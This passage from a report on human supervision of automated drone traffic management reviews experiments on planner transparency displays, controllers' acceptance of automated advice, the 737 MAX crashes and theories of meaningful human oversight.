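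The planner then tries to improve that route by sampling only points that could lie on a shorter one. *Informed RRT* (Gammell, Srinivasa and Barfoot, 2014) showed that these points also form an ellipse, which shrinks as the planner finds shorter routes. If the destination is 6 kilometres away and the first route is 7 kilometres long, the ellipse extends ½ × √(7² − 6²), or about 1.8 kilometres, to either side of the direct line. Once the planner finds a route of 6.5 kilometres, the ellipse extends only 1.25 kilometres. Given unlimited time, the route approaches the shortest possible. Zou's version, which also checked for moving aircraft, stopped after 200 random points or 150 points in the tree, so its route could be noticeably longer than necessary.

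When Informed RRT* fails, it leaves a tree of branches spreading in many directions. The software has checked each branch and found it clear. In one failure that Zou illustrates, a headwind kept all the branches on the left from getting across an airliner's protected corridor, which suggested that the drone had a better chance on the right. Zeta*-SIPP leaves a neater picture, but in Zou's view it gives a person no clear direction to try next.

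Informed RRT* gives supervisors only a hint. With 200 random points, part of the map may be empty just because few points happened to fall there, so supervisors can learn more from a branch than from a gap. Even a branch that was clear during the search may no longer be safe if an aircraft has since changed speed.

### Sixteen participants and eight runs each

The participants were TU Delft staff and students who were all drone experts or UTM researchers. Zou recruited them instead of controllers partly because earlier studies pointed to a separate supervisor role, and partly because the earlier survey had found no significant difference between the needs of controllers and drone operators. The survey's sample was so small that this finding is weak support for the choice. People who study UTM may also find a search tree easier to read than working supervisors would.

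After a briefing and ten training runs, each participant completed eight measured five-minute runs, one for each combination of two planners and four traffic scenarios.

| Scenario | Crewed aircraft | Drones | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, normal | 3 | 8 | Rerouted one drone |
| Simple, failure | 3 | 8 | Found no route for one drone |
| Complex, normal | 4, including an emergency helicopter | 16 | Rerouted four drones |
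| Complex, failure | 4, including an emergency helicopter | 16 | Rerouted four drones and found no route for a fifth |

Participants had to keep every drone at least 1 km from crewed aircraft and complete the deliveries with as little delay as possible. They could not instruct crewed aircraft. Each run began with all eight displays switched off. Zou varied the order of the runs and used mirror images of the same traffic for the two planners, so that participants would not recognise a scenario.

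Every participant had all eight buttons in every run, so there was no comparison condition without transparency displays. The experiment can therefore show which displays people chose to open, but not whether the displays made them safer or faster.

The minimum distance was also only horizontal, as it was for half the controllers in Janisch's third simulation. This simplification probably produced more conflicts than a real service would have, and may have made the horizontal CPA seem more important.

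Zou arranged the routing failures so that both planners would fail for the same drone. Zeta*-SIPP used squares 1 km wide, and Informed RRT* was limited to 200 random points. A usable route could still exist, and a person had a fair chance of finding one. But in a real service, the drone might be trapped, and looking for a detour would waste time the supervisor needs to land it.

### Which displays people opened

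The two CPA displays were on the longest. Many participants switched them on at the start of a run and left them on. The CPA on the flying route was on significantly longer than the waypoint dots, the manoeuvring space or the explored space (p < 0.001 for each).

The right-clicks show more clearly that the CPA on the flying route mattered more than the CPA on the direct route. All 16 participants asked for its details more often, since the test result Zou reports is the highest possible for that number of people. They used the flying route to look for conflicts and mostly consulted the direct route when they were thinking of sending a drone straight to its destination.

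Zou suggests that participants needed this help because the aircraft flew at very different speeds, the wind affected the drones, and some crewed aircraft followed complicated paths. The worked case supports this explanation, because a drone that crosses well behind an airliner can still come too close to it.

Some participants kept the waypoint dots on, while others almost never used them. Even those who kept them on seldom opened the details, apparently because they just wanted the turning points to stand out. Zou points out that the details would matter more in a city, where a supervisor might have to check that a drone will clear tall buildings. This simulation did not include drone height.

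Participants usually looked at the wind display briefly before changing a drone's route and then switched it off, probably because the arrows and particles cluttered the map. How long a display stays on is therefore a poor guide to its value. A supervisor may need only two seconds to see that the wind is against a drone, while a CPA cross can stay on the screen for five minutes without anyone looking at it. Eye tracking, or questions during the run, would help to distinguish displays that supervisors are using from those they have merely left on.

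The geofence grid was the least used display. It looked the same in every run, and participants had little need for it because they used geofences in only 10 of 128 runs. They preferred to take over individual drones. The controllers in Janisch's first simulation had also wanted to steer individual drones, but could do so only with geofences.

This preference made sense in Zou's simulator, because both planners already kept most drones away from crewed aircraft. A person could deal with the exceptions individually when there were eight or 16 drones, but might not have time with hundreds. Zou also expects geofences to be useful when a helicopter's path is hard to predict, because they keep an area clear for longer than the software predicts the helicopter will be there.

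One participant used both methods at once. They closed squares to keep one drone farther from a landing aircraft, and took over a second drone so that it could fly straight through the closed squares to its destination. This reduced the side effects of the geofence, but left the participant responsible for a drone in airspace closed to the others.

### What changed when the planner failed

In normal traffic, participants hardly used the explored space. They opened both it and the manoeuvring space significantly more in the failure scenarios. The table shows how unlikely these differences would be by chance, corrected for multiple comparisons.

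| Comparison | Manoeuvring space | Explored space |
|---|---|---|
| Simple traffic: failure and normal | p < 0.001 | p = 0.002 |
| Complex traffic: failure and normal | p = 0.006 | p = 0.040 |
| Normal traffic: simple and complex | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Doubling the number of drones therefore changed what people opened less than a single failure did. Traffic density may still matter, because 16 drones in five minutes is light traffic compared with what UTM is supposed to handle.

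The results partly agree with the survey, in which Zou and Borst found that people wanted more engineering information after a failure. Participants did use the explored space in live traffic, but they moved the slider on the search process in only eight of 128 runs (6.25%) and almost never opened the cost values. A supervisor with a drone heading towards an airliner needs to know where a route might exist, and watching the planner's search is a slow way to find out. Zou thinks the animation is better suited to training and to reviewing incidents.

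Zou designed the manoeuvring space and explored space displays mainly to explain the software's behaviour, but participants also used them to plan their own interventions. Before steering a drone by hand, for example, some checked the manoeuvring space to see how far the drone could go on its battery.

### Most failures had a human solution

In the simple failure scenario, 15 of the 16 participants solved the problem with each planner. In the complex one, where the drone was in conflict with two crewed aircraft, 11 solved it with Zeta*-SIPP and 12 with Informed RRT*. A difference of one participant is not meaningful evidence that either planner is better.

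A drone lost separation from an aircraft in only one of the 128 runs, during a simple failure scenario. The participant wanted the delivery to succeed and did not use the immediate-landing command, even when the drone was very close to the aircraft. More route information on the displays could not have prevented this, since the participant's priorities were the problem. A rule requiring the drone to land if no safe route existed by a certain time would have removed the temptation to keep trying.

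When the planner worked, human intervention did not reliably make traffic more efficient. Some participants reduced the separation between drones to save time, while others increased the safety margin and accepted more delay. About 30% took no control action in the normal scenarios because they judged the traffic safe. That is a reasonable way to supervise, and a company that measured supervisors by how often they intervened would misjudge those who worked this way.

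In the complex failure scenario, most participants concentrated on the drone without a route and left the others to the software. Average physical demand fell, probably because they had stopped adjusting other flights. Leaving those flights to the software worked because it managed them correctly. Participants never faced a second fault at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed one.

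It also did not include a fault that the software failed to recognise, such as an out-of-date helicopter position. A CPA calculated from that position could look safe too, so the supervisor would need an independent source, or at least the age of the data, which was not one of the eight displays.

### Workload and preferences

Participants rated their workload after each run on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Workload was generally lower with Informed RRT*, most clearly in the complex failure scenario (p = 0.044). That result is fragile because comparing the two planners in four scenarios makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. A standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

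Zou's main explanation is that the explored space of Informed RRT* gave participants better clues. After a failure, participants tended to use it more than the explored space of Zeta*-SIPP, but the difference was not significant. Zou also mentions a second mechanism. As a drone's battery runs down, the area in which it can manoeuvre shrinks. The same 200 random points then cover that area more densely, so Informed RRT* becomes more likely to find any remaining route. Participants who handed the drone back may therefore have had an easier time because a second attempt was more likely to succeed, whatever they saw on the display.

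Ten participants preferred Informed RRT*, and six preferred Zeta*-SIPP. If each person had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Those who preferred Informed RRT* mentioned its clues about where to look for a route. Those who preferred Zeta*-SIPP disliked the other planner's randomness and valued getting the best available route. Average frustration was also generally higher with Informed RRT*, even though overall workload was lower.

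Zou suggests using Zeta*-SIPP by default, for efficient routes in normal traffic, and letting the supervisor switch to Informed RRT* after a failure, when it would provide better clues. A supervisor could also direct Informed RRT* to take more of its random points from a promising part of the map. If the supervisor chose badly, the search would become slower or miss a better route elsewhere, so the software should still sample some points from the rest of the map.

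Participants rated the interface as acceptable after 116 of the 128 runs. They said its deficiencies required improvement after three runs, all of which involved complex failures with Zeta*-SIPP. The participants in those three runs thought the available information did not help them enough to solve the problem.

### Handing a drone back to a planner that is still stuck

The failures typically began when a new crewed aircraft was about to enter the airspace. The software searched for new routes, found none for one of the drones and displayed an orange message in the corner. Participants often overlooked these messages because they were watching the map. Some were confused about why the drone had not changed course, until they noticed the new aircraft and saw that its route crossed the drone's.

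A better display would mark the change where the supervisor is already looking. The new aircraft's route could flash on the map, with a line to the drone that cannot get around it. Zou concludes that showing what has changed in the traffic may explain a failure better than showing the details of the search. A short written explanation would also help, but it can mislead if it names only one cause. For example, "Insufficient battery" is incomplete if the drone would have had enough battery without the headwind and the new aircraft.

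Next, the participant had to find a way to resolve the conflict. In the failure scenarios, around 40% intervened just once, with the drone that had no route. Others had to enter one heading after another and check the closest point of approach (CPA) each time, because the simulator showed the result of a heading only after the participant had given the command.

In the worked case, if the drone immediately turned 20 degrees left, it would pass about 1,057 metres from the airliner, just outside the minimum. If it turned 20 degrees right, the distance would fall to about 687 metres. The safer turn is towards the side the airliner is approaching from, which many people would not expect. A preview listing possible headings with the predicted distance for each would let the supervisor compare them without first putting the drone on a worse course.

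Participants took over drones significantly more often in the complex failure scenario than in either normal one. Some handed a drone back to the UTM system, hoping it would find a route, and took control again when it did not. Each time they handed a drone back, the planner searched again, but with the same coarse grid or limited number of random points. One participant wrote, "sometimes I switched back to the UTM but then regretted it".

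The first of two changes Zou proposes is a preview of the route the software would give the drone if it regained control. The supervisor could then reject a long detour, or a route that passes too close to an aircraft, before handing over control. Zou warns that studying previews could also delay the response, and recommends testing this. The display could limit the delay by showing only the proposed route and its closest distance to other aircraft at first, with everything else available on a click.

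The second change is a prompt to resume automatic control. After a failure, the software would keep checking whether it could find a route and alert the supervisor when it did. The supervisor could accept the route or keep flying the drone by hand. If no prompt appears in Zou's design, the planner has not found a route, so there is no point in trying to hand the drone back.

That works only if the software is still searching. A crashed planner would also produce no prompt, so the display should show when the last search finished, for example "no route, checked 3 seconds ago". A proposed route can also go out of date while the supervisor reads it. In ten seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 150 metres, and the airliner in the worked case moves 700. The software should check the route again when the supervisor accepts it, and keep the drone under manual control if the route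 is no longer safe.

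## Whether transparency improves supervision

Zou's live-traffic experiment did not compare supervision with and without transparency displays. Other experiments have varied how much people see, but they measured different kinds of improvement:

- Understanding: the person can correctly say what the automation is doing and why.
- Trust: the person feels able to rely on it.
- Appropriate reliance: the person accepts its good decisions and rejects its bad ones.
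- Workload: supervising takes less effort, or at least no more.
- Safety: fewer aircraft come too close to each other.

A display can improve some of a supervisor's understanding, trust, workload and performance while worsening others. A supervisor who sees that the planner is using an outdated position for a helicopter understands the planner better, trusts it less, has to work harder to find another route, and may prevent a collision. Another supervisor may be so impressed by a detailed display that they trust the planner more and check it less.

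### Understanding a planner one layer at a time

Zou tested understanding with 40 staff and students at TU Delft, who had a general idea of route planning but no detailed knowledge of the algorithms. The study divided the information about a planner into six levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | The final route |
| 1 | The area in which the route has to lie, given its maximum length |
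| 2 | The grid or random points on which the planner works |
| 3 | The points it explored, and the cost of a route through each |
| 4 | The tree of routes it tried |
| 5 | An animation of the search |

The experiment used only Levels 1 to 5 because volunteers in the trial runs struggled to finish on time when they started at Level 0. Half the participants studied Theta*, the grid-based algorithm from Janisch's third simulation, and the other half studied Informed RRT*. At each level, participants could add or remove obstacles and watch the route change. They then answered the same eight questions, such as whether the planner always finds the shortest route, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They could also say that they did not have enough information.

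Each group of 20 people gave 160 answers per level.

| | Theta*, Level 1 | Theta*, Level 5 | Informed RRT*, Level 1 | Informed RRT*, Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 (32%) | 87 (54%) | 75 (47%) | 101 (63%) |
| Wrong | 76 | 70 | 59 | 56 |
| "Unable to answer" | 33 | 3 | 26 | 3 |
| Average confidence | 58.5 | 75.2 | 57.3 | 72.8 |

Participants gave more correct answers as they saw more, but the number of wrong answers hardly fell. Mainly, they stopped saying they could not answer. Their confidence also rose whether they were right or wrong, and it rose more consistently than their scores. Zou measured this consistency with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if every participant ranks the levels in the same order and 0 if they share no order. The coefficient was 0.63 for confidence and 0.31 for correct answers with Theta*, and 0.59 and 0.21 with Informed RRT*. In a control room,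 this would carry a risk as well as benefits, because a supervisor who knows they do not understand a route may ask for help, while one who is confidently wrong probably won't.

Some partial information made participants do worse. On a question about which points Theta* examines, the number of correct answers rose from three to six over the first three levels, then fell to one when the search tree appeared. The display coloured whole grid squares, which misled people into thinking the planner examined the entire area of each square, when it examines only a single point in it. With Informed RRT*, 12 people correctly answered a question about the search tree at Level 1, but only eight did at Level 2 and seven at Level 3. At those levels they could see random points and explored points that did not always coincide, but not the tree that connected them. At Level 4 they saw the tree, and 15 answered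 correctly.

Zou concludes that people unfamiliar with an algorithm often need the full picture to understand it, and suggests that Levels 2 and 3 could be dropped because Level 4 includes what they show. That seems sensible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the displays from that of practice, because everyone went through the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times. A comparison group that stayed at Level 1 for all five rounds would have shown how much people learn just from experimenting with obstacles.

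Participants understood Informed RRT* better than Theta* (p = 0.004), although Zou had expected the opposite. The dissertation reports an effect size of 0.707, which would be large, but its formula gives about 0.45 for 40 people, which is a medium effect. The correct answers to some questions also differed between the planners, so the questions may have been easier for one of them.

Participants took about 50 minutes on average to reach these scores, and they had no traffic to watch. Displays like these therefore seem more useful for training than for a supervisor with two minutes to act.

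### Advice that controllers would have given themselves

In the MAHALO project, Westin, Borst and colleagues studied whether controllers accepted a computer's advice and how strongly they agreed with it. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* reports their simulations with 34 controllers, two of whom they excluded because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. In each run, two aircraft at cruising height were on course to meet, and the software advised turning one of them.

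The simplest display showed the advised heading as a line. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third also gave a written explanation that included the software's target distance. The advice came in three kinds. Personal advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, group advice imitated the group's, and optimised advice did not account for the controllers' preferences. Each controller saw every combination of display and advice in two traffic scenarios.

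The display had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, self-rated understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more information. The kind of advice had a larger effect, but not always in the same direction.

| Simulation | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, first scenario | Optimised, over personal and group |
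| Italy, second scenario | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first scenario | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, second scenario | Personal and group, over optimised |

The optimised advice differed between the two countries. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the run and usually called for a small turn that would keep the aircraft 6 to 8 nautical miles apart. In Sweden it came more than a minute later and aimed for a separation of about 10.5 nautical miles, so controllers had to wait for a solution that many considered excessive. The personalised advice was also only roughly tailored to each controller. It was based on just six examples of how each one solved a given conflict, and most did not solve it the same way each time. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but this fits the Swedish results better than the Italian ones.

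Westin and colleagues also convincingly explain why transparency did not increase agreement. A controller who knows what distance the software is aiming for can compare it with the distance they would have chosen. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised one typically left it unchanged. The others, whom transparency had helped to see that they disagreed, changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles, or almost 5 kilometres. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that the aim of transparency should be an informed decision, whether or not the controller accepts the advice.

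This part of the evidence is only suggestive because each group had just seven or nine people. Comparing the groups on every measure, scenario and display would take 84 tests. About four of these would be significant by chance, and the article reports 11 significant results.

*Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the MAHALO controllers were open to using the system but less keen to act on its output without inspecting it first. Inspecting output before acting on it is a good habit in a supervisor, but it would count as a failure in an experiment that measures success by acceptance.

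### Why experts chose the black box

The ARTIMATION project compared three ways of presenting a solution to a conflict between aircraft. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested the three presentations on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The software used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

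The "black box" display showed the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the order in which to give them. The "heat map" added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts. The "storyboard" presented the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the last moment the controller could act. Participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, studied one display for up to a minute and then drew their own solution.

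All 11 experts preferred the black box. They said they could read it quickly, and it resembled tools they already knew. Participants complained that the heat map covered important information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard took so long to study that a controller might lose sight of other traffic. Among the students, six wanted to use the black box in future, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

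Experts tended to work out their own solution first and then judge the computer's against it. They worried that accepting a plan they had not made would leave them out of the loop and unable to recover quickly if it went wrong. The students were more willing to treat the computer's solution as equal to their own, and some began to doubt theirs when the two differed. An explanation could help them resolve that doubt, but it could also make a mediocre solution more persuasive.

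Participants rated their understanding higher with the black box than with the storyboard (p = 0.030), even though the black box contained no explanation. The higher ratings probably reflect how easy the solution was to follow more than how well participants understood the algorithm. In the harder scenarios, the average rating for understanding why the software had produced its solution was 3.44 out of 5 with all three displays. Nobody tested whether these ratings were justified, and Zou's participants show that confidence can differ greatly from knowledge. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

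The name "black box" is also misleading. The display included the minimum distance between the aircraft, so it already showed controllers the outcome and how to achieve it. In Zou and Borst's terms, it offered operational transparency, and the other two displays added information about the search and its alternatives. The experts' choice therefore matches the survey of controllers and drone operators, who also preferred outcomes to inner workings in normal traffic, and is not evidence that controllers want no information about what the automation will do.

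### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only if the automation is sometimes wrong. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for a search mission. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover it. Software recommended a vehicle and was wrong in 20% of missions.

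The low-transparency display showed how much weight the software gave to each of these criteria. The high-transparency display added bar charts of the software's calculations, with symbols for rain and other conditions the software had taken into account. If the software had overlooked some rain, the symbol was missing from the chart. A careful participant could notice this by comparing the chart with the map.

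In an earlier experiment with uncrewed vehicles, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with the more transparent display used the software's advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster, and reported lower workload and higher trust. But telling them whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make their use of the advice more accurate. This is a reason for caution in UTM design, because the drone experts in Zou and Borst's survey liked the idea of showing a probability on the display.

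Tatasciore and colleagues compared low and high transparency in two new experiments and did not find the same gain in accuracy, although people decided faster with high transparency. Sample size is unlikely to explain the missing gain, because the first experiment had 73 students, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as in the group's earlier studies (0.43 standard deviations). When the researchers combined these results with their earlier ones, higher transparency still improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. Transparency therefore seems to help overall, but not reliably in any one version of the task.

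An overall accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most to a supervisor. In an invented example, the software is right in 80 of 100 missions. Without an explanation, a person accepts 68 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects ten of the 20 bad ones. With an explanation, the person accepts 76 of the good ones but still rejects only ten of the bad ones. Accuracy rises from 78% to 86%, though the person is no better at catching mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the software, so they caught no more bad advice than before, or even less.

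This matters more in UTM than in the experiment. If a planner produces 999 safe routes out of 1,000, nearly all the benefit of supervision comes from noticing the unsafe one, and accepting the safe ones faster adds almost nothing.

### Workload, safety and the reviews

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found only 17 experiments that met their criteria among 1,575 papers. More than half were military, and only two came from civil aviation. In these experiments, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. This conclusion covers people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, but not those who only monitor it. A UTM supervisor may do all three in one shift, and may spend most of a quiet night monitoring.

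Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe an earlier review of five experiments, which found some evidence that transparency leads to more accurate use of automation, but no consistent improvement in performance as transparency increased. One of the five experiments suggested, based on pupil dilation, that transparency increased workload. Bhaskara's review for the Australian defence department's research group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, covers a similar range of outcomes (performance, response time, situation awareness, usability and workload), but not accident rates.

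A later experiment with ships is closer to traffic management. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. This supports the review's conclusion in a setting with professionals and moving traffic. However, people have much more time to react to ships than to a drone near a runway, and interpreting a system's information is only part of supervising it.

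Direct evidence on safety is scarce, partly because serious errors are rare even in simulators. Drones lost separation in one of Zou's 128 live-traffic runs. If transparency displays halved that rate, an experiment would need about 6,000 runs with the displays and 6,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can make errors more frequent by making the traffic harder, but the results may not apply to ordinary traffic.

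### What the Boeing 737 MAX can and cannot show

Accidents also provide evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose nuclear control-room experiment challenged the lumberjack effect, worked with their colleague Joe on a 2022 article that treats the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as real-world experience with automation transparency. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On each flight, a faulty sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Before the first crash, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had to deal with a system they did not know existed.

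This lack of information probably did harm. The case supports telling supervisors which automatic functions exist, when they are active and which data they are using. In UTM, for example, supervisors would see that the planner has just moved a drone because of a helicopter position that is 40 seconds old. The case offers much less support for showing them search trees and other engineering displays, because the crews lacked far more basic information.

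The accidents also had other causes, including a design that let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS and a cockpit full of competing alarms. No comparable flights had the same fault and a more transparent cockpit, so we can't tell how much transparency alone would have helped. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by the second crash, and the crew used the switches that disabled its control of the tail, but they still could not recover the aircraft. People who know what automation is doing also need enough time and the physical means to correct it.

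A UTM supervisor's position differs from a 737 MAX pilot's in other ways. The supervisor's job is to watch the software, so they know that it is rerouting drones, and they are neither on board nor fighting the controls. They may also have dozens of drones to watch, which makes it easier to miss one that the software is steering wrongly. The 737 MAX is therefore a strong warning against hidden automation, but it helps little in deciding how much a busy traffic display should show.

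### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different levels of transparency. The low-transparency display in MAHALO was a line on a map, while ARTIMATION's simplest display already included instructions and a predicted distance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment that compared medium with high transparency and left out the low level because it had consistently led to poor results. Showing some of the automation's reasons instead of none may help a great deal, and showing the rest may add very little, but a review would describe both changes as "increased transparency".

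The effect of transparency also depends on how reliable the automation is. No condition in MAHALO used deliberately wrong advice, so controllers had little opportunity to use the explanations to catch a mistake. When automation makes frequent errors, an explanation can show people which of its decisions are still sound. Tatasciore and colleagues cite evidence that transparency makes people less likely to reject good advice from an unreliable aid.

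How much an explanation helps can depend on the supervisor's expertise. An experienced controller can compare a proposed turn with the one they would have made, and often needs only the heading and distance to do so. A student has less to compare it with and may learn more from the explanation. Even experienced supervisors may be in the student's position when they oversee hundreds of drones, because nobody can form their own plan for each one.

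Time pressure limits how much of an explanation people can use. Tatasciore and colleagues note that people use automation less well under high time pressure or when they have a second task, and that transparency does not seem to offset this. The controllers in ARTIMATION made the same point from experience, and thought detailed explanations would suit planning and training better than live conflicts.

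Advice also differs from supervision. In MAHALO, ARTIMATION and the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, the software proposed something and waited for a person to decide. The service that Zou studies has already sent the route by the time the supervisor sees it. Someone who has to press "accept" has a reason to read the explanation, while a UTM supervisor can let a route pass without looking at it.

### Will supervisors ask for an explanation?

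One way to reconcile these findings is to show explanations only when a supervisor asks for them. Participants in ARTIMATION generally wanted this, especially for complex conflicts, and Zou and Borst recommend it for UTM. It keeps the map clear in normal traffic and lets people with different backgrounds choose what they need. In live simulated traffic, Zou's participants opened more displays when the planner failed.

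Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to read an explanation more carefully if they had deliberately chosen it than if it was always in front of them. In part of their study, participants could choose low or high transparency for each mission, but they used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed display. They chose high transparency in 41% of missions, more often in those that seemed difficult.

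Participants did not ask for the fuller display more often on high-risk missions, even though they knew that a wrong decision on those missions would cost them more of their bonus. Losing part of a bonus is much less serious than a collision, and the participants were students, so professionals might behave differently. An earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe had a higher request rate, at 68%. People who could request information decided faster than those who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate.

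Requests also depend on the supervisor suspecting a problem. In the first experiment, participants could choose the display in 50 missions, and the software gave wrong advice in about ten of them. If their requests were unrelated to whether the advice was wrong, they would have gone without the fuller display for about six of the ten errors. People may do somewhat better if the errors fall in missions that look difficult, but an out-of-date helicopter position may give them no reason to ask for it.

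Asking for high transparency was probably easier in the experiment than it would be at work. People in a pilot study had been reluctant to choose it, so the researchers made it appear without delay or clutter on the screen. With a helicopter approaching, a UTM supervisor might have to select a drone, open a menu and wait while a search tree covers part of the map.

Software could instead decide when to show more. Zou mentions systems that detect a user's confusion and adjust the display, but warns that unexpected changes to the screen can also confuse people. A simpler rule would be to automatically show any predicted loss of separation, old position data, or change in traffic that has left a drone without a route. The supervisor could then open the drone's remaining range or the search tree if needed. Nobody would have to suspect a fault first, provided the software can recognise these three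 conditions.

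## How to test whether human oversight works

A better display helps only if the supervisor has the power, the time and the will to act on what it shows. Testing has to cover all of these, so a company first needs to define effective oversight.

### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only with:

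- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know which action would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away;
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they can influence it, have access to the relevant knowledge, and can control their own actions. They are effective if they also have fitting intentions.

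A supervisor can lack any one of these and have the rest. If the land command never reaches the drone, the button that sends it is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to influence the system. If the supervisor's bonus depends on completed deliveries, the supervisor may hesitate to press even a working button. As software improves and errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply, according to research by Bastani and Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could also encourage the right intentions.

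Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the task. For a UTM supervisor, it is partly a question of time, measured in seconds.

### Tracking and tracing

Control can also be a property of the whole system, including the people who designed it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops such an account for autonomous weapons, extends it to other machines, and sets two necessary conditions for control.

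The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, and to still do so if these were different. For example, image-recognition software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was really detecting snow in the background. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A route planner could have a similar flaw if it gave way to every aircraft labelled "emergency" but ignored a rescue helicopter whose label was missing.

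The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system, even if that person was not in control at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for deciding to drink before driving.

### A conflict that the supervisor sees too late

In this invented case, the planner finds no new route for a parcel drone and leaves it on its old one. An alert sounds 20 seconds before the drone would come too close to an emergency helicopter. The supervisor takes 6 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to work out which aircraft are involved and 5 to choose and send a landing command. The command takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the drone needs 8 more to get clear. The total is 31 seconds, 11 more than are available.

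The supervisor is awake, wants to prevent the conflict and eventually understands it, but lacks the causal power to prevent it. The landing command works, but in this conflict it is no better than a pseudo-option. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the supervisor is therefore neither effective nor morally responsible for the loss of separation.

The system also fails the tracking condition. The regulator, the drone company and the supervisor would all rather lose a parcel than endanger a helicopter crew, but the software's behaviour does not reflect that preference. It would if the software automatically landed any drone that still had no route 30 seconds before a conflict, but the supervisor would be just as powerless as before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, because the reasons that a system tracks can be those of designers or policy-makers instead of the operator's.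 A system can therefore meet this condition for meaningful human control while its supervisor contributes nothing.

Tracing responsibility depends on what happened earlier. If a manager set the alert at 20 seconds although training records showed that people needed 31, the manager is responsible. If the supervisor ignored a caution two minutes before the conflict, the supervisor is partly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case with pilots and collision-avoidance equipment. Pilots should check beforehand that their equipment will let them do their duty, but they have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. Although a UTM supervisor can test a button at the start of a shift, they can't check whether the alert comes early enough.

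The invented 20 seconds may not be unusually short for a person. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. That figure may not hold for a control room, which is a good reason to measure recovery time there.

### The objection that supervisors are there to take the blame

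A supervisor without enough time can still be useful to the company by taking the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the supervisor protects the technology's reputation at their own expense.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work as designed, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. According to Elish, an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failure in the handover can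 only count as the pilot's. A UTM company could similarly make failures count as the supervisor's by certifying that its software always raises an alert, without checking whether anyone can respond to it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews 41 policy documents and argues that they rely on people to correct algorithms, although most evidence suggests that people do this badly. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed software and shifts blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed poor investigative work.

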